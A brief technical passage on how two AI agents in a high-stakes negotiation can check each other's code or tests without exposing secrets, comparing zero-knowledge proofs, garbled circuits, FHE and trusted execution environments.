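In a single high-stakes meeting, the agents can spend hours on a check. If they can agree on a public validator, each can give the other a zero-knowledge proof without sending its code, even in encrypted form. If the test depends on both agents' secrets, such as two reserve prices, a garbled circuit with protection against malicious parties is fast enough and works with single-use keys. FHE makes sense mainly when B must keep its test secret and the test is too large to garble. If only a language model can make the judgment,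 they need TEEs, preferably from two makers and run by organizations that neither agent controls.

Rivals shouldn't send secrets to a TEE that the other side physically controls, whatever its attestation report shows. Each should keep its code on its own computer and use a zero-knowledge proof or a garbled circuit. If they can't express their test as a circuit of manageable size, they have to find a host that both trust or interact without checking each other's code.
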